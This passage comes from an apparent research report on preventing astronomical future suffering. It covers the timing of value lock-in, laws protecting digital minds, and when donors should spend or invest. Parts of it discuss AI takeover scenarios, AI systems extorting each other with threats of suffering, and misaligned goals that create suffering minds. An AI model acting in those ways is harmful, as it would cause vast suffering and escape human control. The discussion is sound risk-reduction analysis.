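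Competition could also remove the values, as it could remove costly protections for digital workers. Vaintrob and West compare such AI systems to today's farmers, who may care about their animals but struggle to compete if they treat them more kindly.

*A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions* finds similar weak points in efforts to make influential people, such as those in the technology industry, more sympathetic to animals. These efforts depend on those people's values affecting transformative AI, the AI keeping those values, and the values not favouring the wrong animals.

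Values that survive the AI transition might still do harm. Vaintrob and West imagine a future in which farming would have ended on its own, but an AI system with fixed beliefs about how to treat farm animals keeps some of it going. A commenter asked whether this meant a system told to reduce suffering on farms might prevent the abolition of farming, since it couldn't pursue its goal without farms. Dickens replied that a superintelligence that could misunderstand its instructions so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway.

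His reply works for crude misunderstandings, but not for a system that correctly follows a rule its makers chose badly. West's example is a declaration of rights for all beings that forbids disrupting their genetic structure in ways that threaten their healthy functioning. If that rule became permanent, it might stop people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain, even though it sounds kind to animals. This is a reason to teach AI systems general concern for others and good moral reasoning, as Vaintrob and West prefer, instead of detailed rules about hens.

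### Legal protection for digital minds

Vaintrob and West leave digital minds out of their review, but their test can be applied to the campaigner's work. That work does better than farming reform in one respect, because a law protecting digital minds is much less likely to become irrelevant. The transition would probably make hens less important to the economy and digital minds far more important.

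The campaigner still needs a reason to think the law would survive until AI systems start enforcing it. The law would probably be most at risk between the arrival of the first large digital workforce and the start of AI enforcement, when employers would have a strong incentive to get an expensive protection repealed.

She also must decide what the law should protect before anyone knows which digital minds can suffer. Much as in West's example of genetic modification, a right not to be altered could stop engineers from removing a mind's capacity for agony. A right not to be deleted could keep a mind running even if its existence was unbearable. And a law that covered only systems resembling today's chatbots might miss nearly all the minds that mattered.

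A less specific law could avoid some of these mistakes. It might require developers to look for evidence of suffering and reduce any they found, but leave the methods to future experts. However, its effect would depend more on the judgement of whoever interpreted it, and a hostile government could easily interpret it to mean almost nothing.

### Conflict and malevolent rulers

S-risk researchers often work on dangers that don't depend on public attitudes. For example, two powerful AI systems with incompatible goals might try to force concessions from each other by threatening to create enormous suffering, or a sadistic person might gain permanent power.

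People in this field recognise how hard it is to predict such dangers. Making AI safe requires foreseeing how people will build it, and preventing suffering from a conflict between AI systems also requires foreseeing what those systems will do in a world they have already transformed. Many researchers chose the subject by starting from a kind of outcome that would be exceptionally bad and looking for ways it could happen, rather than from a problem they knew how to solve. This makes their predictions less reliable, because the scenario that looks worst after a long search may be the one whose danger they have overestimated most.

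Their main reason for hope is that agents tend to preserve their goals and pursue them in many different circumstances. Nobody can predict the wars of the next million years, but people may be able to influence the goals of the first powerful AI systems and how those systems make decisions. If the systems keep their goals, the influence could last. This work has a more direct way to last through lock-in than a law or a company pledge does, because it affects the systems that would lock values in.

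One proposal is to design AI systems so that no small error could make them cause suffering on purpose. A program with a precise description of what people value could be extremely dangerous if a mistake reversed its goal. Another proposal is to prevent training from producing spiteful or sadistic tendencies. Either might reduce s-risks even if developers failed to make AI fully safe.

General work on AI alignment isn't a reliable substitute for work aimed at reducing suffering. It makes a good outcome more likely, but it could also turn a complete failure into a near miss, in which an AI system has goals close to human values but wrong in an important way. If its goals included creating minds but misrepresented their welfare, it could create huge numbers that suffered, whereas a system with no goals concerning minds might create few of them.

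Technical work against s-risks could also come too early. Researchers may have to know roughly how transformative AI will work before they can design useful safeguards, and developers then have to adopt those safeguards. If AI progress is fast, the designs may be clear enough to study but not yet settled for only a few years.

Some people, including some who have studied the problem, doubt that anyone can predictably improve what happens after the AI transition. Vaintrob and West give as an example an announcement about a change of leadership at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks.

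Political work against malevolent rulers requires less knowledge of how AI systems will work. Courts, elections and divided control over powerful AI could make it harder for one person to seize permanent power. These safeguards need to last only until someone else has locked in a better future, or until no one can seize such power. But they take a long time to build and might fail in a single coup. The people most likely to attempt a coup also have the strongest motive to weaken the safeguards beforehand.

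## How the expected date changes the case for acting early

A donor who wants to prevent astronomical suffering could pay for any of this work today. Or she could invest her money and let someone spend a larger sum in twenty years, when people should know more about AI systems and which minds can suffer. But if lock-in happens before then, the money will come too late to influence it.

### A fund that waits

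The example below is this report's own illustration. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year after inflation, and a dollar does the same expected good whenever somebody spends it, as long as lock-in hasn't happened. Lock-in has a constant yearly chance, with a median of m years. Waiting t years then multiplies the fund's expected impact by

1.05^t × 2^(−t/m)

After 20 years the fund is 2.65 times as large. If m is 10, there is a 25% chance that lock-in hasn't happened by then, so waiting multiplies the expected impact by about 0.66. If m is 100, the chance is 87%, and waiting multiplies the expected impact by about 2.3. Waiting breaks even when m is about 14 years. Combining AGI forecasts with guesses about the lag gave an early date about 11 years away and a late date about 76 years away, so waiting reduces the expected impact if the early date is right and increases it if the late date is right.

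This simple version leaves out several factors that could matter as much as the date. The table adds them one at a time, with illustrative numbers.

| Assumption added to the basic example | Effect of waiting 20 years, m = 10 | Effect of waiting 20 years, m = 100 | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 2.3 | 14 years |
| The fund has a 2% yearly chance of being lost or drifting from its aims | 0.44 | 1.5 | 24 years |
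| Later donors choose well 80% of the time instead of 60% | 0.88 | 3.1 | 11 years |
| Impact grows with the square root of the money spent | 0.41 | 1.4 | 28 years |
| Other spending grows 10% a year, and a dollar's value falls in proportion | 0.10 | 0.34 | None |

Learning makes waiting more attractive, while drift, diminishing returns and crowding make it less attractive. Diminishing returns also favor splitting the money between now and later, because the first dollars spent at either date do more good than the last.

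The half-life of influence doesn't appear in the formula because the yearly chance of lock-in is constant. If lock-in still hasn't happened in 20 years, work that starts then has the same chance of lasting until lock-in as work that starts today. The half-life does matter if the donor knows the date. Suppose lock-in will come in exactly 35 years, influence has a half-life of 20 years and work takes ten years to have any effect. Waiting 20 years would then multiply the impact by 5.3, because the money grows and its effects have less time to fade. If the date were 25 years away, the same wait would reduce the impact to zero, because the work would take effect only after lock-in.

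### Expecting lock-in soon

People who expect lock-in within about a decade usually favour direct work now, such as research, lobbying and campaigning. The most extreme version is the view that William MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. On this view, the sudden leap that Hanson calls "foom" might take only days or weeks. The goals of the resulting system, or of whoever controlled it, would then determine what happened to every reachable star. If that leap is close, donors have little time to let their money grow.

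Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It considers how likely each world is separately from how much good a person could do in it. Someone who thinks 2035 is the most likely date could still plan for 2045 if their work would accomplish far more in that world.

If lock-in comes early, people who already have the right skills and contacts are better placed to influence it. The AI safety community now has close ties to the leading companies, so Forethought expects unusual concerns like digital sentience to receive more attention than they would if a government project or Chinese companies took the lead later. Money is less useful if lock-in comes early, because nobody can hire and train enough people to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Backing candidates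 for junior political offices would take too long.

The note's tentative advice depends on the type of work:

- Experienced people who work directly on preventing an AI takeover should concentrate on the earlier dates.
- People who fund that work should concentrate on dates closer to 2035.
- People trying to improve a future without a takeover should concentrate on later dates, such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare.

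The campaigner for digital minds mostly does the last kind of work, so under this advice she would plan for a later date than many people expect. But the advice applies only if the later date wouldn't greatly reduce what she could achieve, and Forethought is unsure whether it would. If her best opportunity is to talk to the few people at AI companies who currently listen to her, she may have far more influence in the next two years than in the 2040s.

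### Expecting it late

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) gives the standard case for patience. If civilisation could last billions of years, waiting a few centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future. At 5% a year, an invested fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, its share of the world's wealth also grows sevenfold.

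The risk of lock-in greatly reduces the expected gain from waiting. If m is 100 years, the chance that values are still open after 200 years is one in four, so the expected gain falls to about 4,300-fold. If m is 10 years, waiting 200 years would leave less than 2% of the original expected impact.

MacAskill mentions this risk only in a footnote. He uses a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which the good that money does at a given time depends on how much people spend, how quickly returns diminish, and how good the opportunities are. His paper is about the last of these, which he calls "influentialness". He leaves out the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in because the model counts it in a separate discount rate. Ben Snodin objects to this in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, and he is surely right when it comes to a donor deciding whether to wait,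 because the money has to arrive before lock-in whichever part of the model accounts for that.

MacAskill's main argument is that people alive today are very unlikely to be among the most influential ever. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person's prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the person is in that group than if they aren't. For a good randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, that ratio is about three. MacAskill also finds it suspicious when people's reasoning picks out their own lifetime as unusually influential, and thinks it more likely that the reasoning has gone wrong.

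This is a strong argument against confidence that we live at the most important time in all of history, but donors don't need to believe that. They can't send money a million years into the future, so they only need to compare the present with dates their money could reach. If this century and the nine after it are equally likely to be the most influential of the ten, this one starts with a 10% chance. Evidence that is three times as likely if this century is the most influential than if it isn't raises that to 25%. MacAskill accepts that the claim is much more plausible when restricted to the next thousand years, though he still considers it unlikely that people today can do the most good.

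His other argument is that people have become better at influencing the long run because they know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival. To help the distant future, that person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it. People in 2200 may think the same about us. This matters to the campaigner because nobody today can reliably tell which digital minds suffer. But later knowledge helps her only if it arrives before the rules become permanent.

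Trammell (2020) gives a further reason to wait, based on what other donors do. He considers a patient philanthropist who shares a cause with donors who want results sooner. She often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to subsidise the group's later spending, which moves its whole schedule closer to the one she prefers. Her relative gain is greatest when she has only a small share of the money, because the other donors are already paying for the present and she can concentrate on the times they neglect.

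In 2021 Trammell helped set up a fund based on this idea. According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), it aimed to raise $100 million, and he expected it to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". The approach of lock-in could bring such a spike in need, but the fund's managers might not recognise it, because a government's power could become permanent years before anyone knew.

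Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, applied these ideas to s-risks in *Thoughts on patient philanthropy* (2020). He favoured both financial saving and investments such as movement-building and research, because he thought there were few urgent ways to reduce s-risks directly and there might be more later. He also warned that a high expected return comes with risk, so a cautious investor should treat it as equal to a lower guaranteed return. If she treats a risky 5% as equal to a guaranteed 3%, the break-even m rises from 14 years to 23.

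Baumann's own work followed this plan. In the Sentience Institute podcast episode *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research* (2021), he described the priority as "capacity building", meaning building a stable community and learning how best to reduce suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* similarly includes building future people's capacity to prevent s-risks. In *AMA* (2020), where he answered readers' questions, Baumann said that success after ten years would mean many more thoughtful people sharing his concern, and a research project established beyond a few effective altruists. Those ten years end in 2030, which is also the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI. If lock-in comes early, people who started building capacity in 2020 would have only a few years to use it.

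Baumann also said that work on s-risks was probably more underfunded than other long-term work, because the largest donor in the field didn't focus on it. This weakens Trammell's argument in this case, because a patient donor can leave current work to other donors only if those donors are funding it.

### Why MacAskill changed his emphasis

In a 2019 essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill compared direct work with "buck-passing", such as saving money or recruiting people who could act later. He suggested a prior probability of about one in 100,000 that this is the most influential century, and thought the evidence might raise it to one in 1,000. By 2025 he thought lock-in this century was more likely than extinction. He now recommends trying to influence AI companies, treaties and laws before lock-in.

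Part of the change comes from forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner. In 2020, MacAskill thought the strongest argument for the importance of the present was that technology is advancing unusually fast, which makes a decisive invention more likely. But he objected that this didn't single out our century from others in the next few thousand years. He later came to think that AGI will probably bring such inventions within decades, which removes that objection. He had also complained that the case for an imminent lock-in wasn't generally based on extrapolating trends, and forecasters now have measurements of AI progress to extrapolate from.

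But he also changed the claim he was assessing. In 2020 he doubted the view that one technology would settle almost everything at a single moment. He now expects several separate lock-ins, which many earlier events could influence. That could be true even if his AGI forecasts had stayed the same. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which makes much the same case, thanks Trammell in its acknowledgements for prompting a return to the project "after many years of dormancy", so the interest in improving futures that humanity survives to see evidently predates the recent forecasts.

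An earlier date also wouldn't be enough to justify the change in MacAskill's recommendation. In the basic fund example, a donor should wait 20 years unless the chance of lock-in during that time is above 62%, and MacAskill hasn't claimed a chance that high. To prefer direct work now, he must also believe that today's opportunities are unusually good, or that money will be much less useful later. The 2019 essay already allowed for something like this, since it said that even a 0.1% chance of living at the most influential time might justify a lot of direct work.

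### Doubting lock-in altogether

People who think values will never lock in have less reason to act early or to save for a decisive moment. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that only a few decisions today have long-term benefits that outweigh the short-term effects of every alternative. He thinks most actions have no large, lasting effect. The chance of an effect also usually falls as its size grows, and if it falls fast enough, enormous effects add almost nothing to an action's expected value. Suppose an action's long-run effects follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of an effect worth more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and effects worth a trillion lives can be ignored.

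Lock-in would make enormous effects less improbable. If an action had a one in ten million chance of changing a lock-in that affected a trillion lives, that chance alone would be worth 100,000 lives in expectation. A normal distribution gives effects that large almost no probability, so whether to use one depends on whether lock-in is plausible and whether ordinary actions have any chance of influencing it.

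Thorstad does accept one possible exception. From the 1990s, the US government spent about $70 million on finding large asteroids that might hit Earth, and the survey has mapped about 95% of those more than a kilometre wide. He estimates that this cost about $7 per expected future life if ten trillion people are still to come. But the inputs he lists, one such impact every 6,000 centuries and a one in a million chance that it would cause extinction, give about $42,000. That is more than the several thousand dollars it takes to save a life today. With a thousand trillion future people, the cost would be about $420, so the exception holds only with a larger estimate of the future population.

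The asteroid survey is a poor model for preventing s-risks. Its value comes from keeping humanity alive, and Thorstad notes that on some views humanity's survival is neutral or even bad. The survey also dealt with a threat whose frequency scientists could estimate. Someone who accepts his narrow longtermism and cares mainly about suffering would probably help the people and animals suffering now.

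### When people agree on the date

Suppose two donors both think the median time to lock-in is 20 years. Both also assume a half-life of 20 years and a lead time of ten, which gives an early influence a 35% chance of taking effect in time and lasting until lock-in. One expects the designers of permanent institutions to copy existing laws, so she puts the chance of carry-through at 30%. The other expects the winners to write new rules from scratch, and puts it at 3%. Their overall estimates are about 11% and 1%, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from their estimates of carry-through.

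Disagreement about whether efforts to reduce future suffering will last until values are locked in affects whether people work on the long run at all, but not necessarily when. If early and late work are equally unlikely to last, that doesn't affect the choice between spending now and waiting. But if people who are present when someone writes the permanent rules have a much better chance of lasting influence than people who passed a law 15 years earlier, that favours waiting.

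Crowding affects timing more directly. In the table, changing m from 10 to 100 makes waiting 3.5 times as attractive. But if m is 100 and other spending grows by 10% a year, waiting is just over a seventh as attractive as it would be without that growth. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and expects governments to devote more resources to AI takeover as the danger becomes obvious. Trammell argues for patience out of the opposite worry, that impatient donors will spend too much too soon. Both could be right about different causes. Governments have an obvious interest in avoiding an AI takeover, but digital minds may have few defenders even in the last year before lock-in.

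People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether the work does good. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about s-risks, argues that we are unaware of so many possible consequences that we often can't justify a precise probability that an action helps overall. We may have only a range, and if it includes both benefit and harm, we can't use expected value to decide what to do.

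Suppose a campaign for digital rights could do either good or an equal amount of harm, and reasonable estimates of the chance that it does good range from 40% to 70%. Its expected value is then between −0.2 and +0.4 times the amount at stake. If the campaign has only a 10% chance of lasting through lock-in, the range shrinks to between −0.02 and +0.04, which still includes zero. The expected date of lock-in affects how likely the campaign is to last, and so how much is at stake, but it doesn't settle whether the campaign is a good idea.

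Waiting is also risky, because a fund's future managers could do harm. It helps if research can supply the missing knowledge, such as whether a certain kind of system feels pain, but much less if the uncertainty comes from possibilities that nobody will think of before lock-in.

In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Magnus Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that people can take appropriate attitudes to suffering and try to reduce it effectively even if adding up consequences gives them no guidance. Someone who adopts this approach has a reason to help that doesn't depend on when lock-in comes, although she can't use it to work out how much harm a delay would do.

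### Trying to delay lock-in

People may also be able to change the date. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends either improving a lock-in or changing its timing, for example through international agreements or limits on computing power that slow the development of AGI. It allows that making an irreversible decision sooner might sometimes be better.

A short delay in lock-in could make a large difference to the campaigner. If lock-in were certain to come in 8 years, work that needs 10 would be too late. If it came six years later, her influence would have an 87% chance of lasting until then, assuming a half-life of 20 years. Another 20 years of delay would cut that chance to 44%, because her early success would have more time to fade. But later campaigners would also have more time to act, so the longer delay could still be better for digital minds.

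The usual argument for delay is option value. If people keep a decision open, they can make it later with more knowledge. Suppose a ten-year delay raised the chance of a good decision from 60% to 80%, the improvement MacAskill uses to explain the value of information. The delay would be worthwhile unless it carried a risk of disaster above about 2.8% a year. The limit would be lower for disasters worse than a bad decision, such as a war that put a sadistic ruler in charge.

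Suffering-focused critics of this argument reply that an option is valuable only if the people who hold it will use it well. In the worst futures, the people in power are likely to be indifferent to suffering or to enjoy causing it, so they may never use their opportunities to stop it. *Beyond Existential Risk* itself describes a hypothetical dictator who avoids learning what is morally valuable so that his preferences won't change. Option value is therefore lowest in the futures that people worried about s-risks most want to prevent.

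A delay can also change who ends up with power. For the Forethought note, Mia and Will estimated the chance that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, it also avoids extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost everything.

| AI can do all AI research by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 76% | 80.1% |
| 2035 | 80% | 86.5% |
| 2045 | 75% | 80.1% |

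They expect slower progress to make a coup less likely in the United States, but they also think China is more likely to take the lead by 2045, and that power is more likely to become concentrated if it does. These guesses are about different worlds, not the effects of a deliberate delay, and the two say they could easily have reached different overall results on another day. Still, the guesses are a reason not to assume that every extra year helps.

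Enforcing a delay can also make the future worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from terrorism but make every future year 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. If a future in which humanity survives without that government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. An authority set up to delay AGI could likewise do more harm than good, especially if it kept its powers after the delay ended.

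Advocates also have to consider how other people will react. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) left attempts to stop technological progress altogether out of his list of interventions because they are likely to cause great controversy and backfire. He preferred seeking common ground with people who have other values. By that standard, a narrow treaty that postpones claims on other stars looks more promising than a campaign against AI in general, since it would require very little of anyone alive today.

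Delaying AGI also keeps humans in control for longer, and Vinding doubts that continued human control lowers s-risks. People already keep billions of animals on factory farms, and some people want their enemies to suffer. With far more powerful technology, people could farm animals and make their enemies suffer on a much larger scale. An AI system that had taken over might have no such motives, though it could still create suffering minds as a by-product of pursuing its goals or in a conflict with another system.

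One advantage of human control is that the campaigner can still try to change people's minds, whereas she would probably have no influence after an AI takeover. But a delay does not help digital minds if the people who eventually decide care about them no more than people do today. She would have to use the extra years to make people care more, and a group campaigning for a delay may have little time left for anything else.
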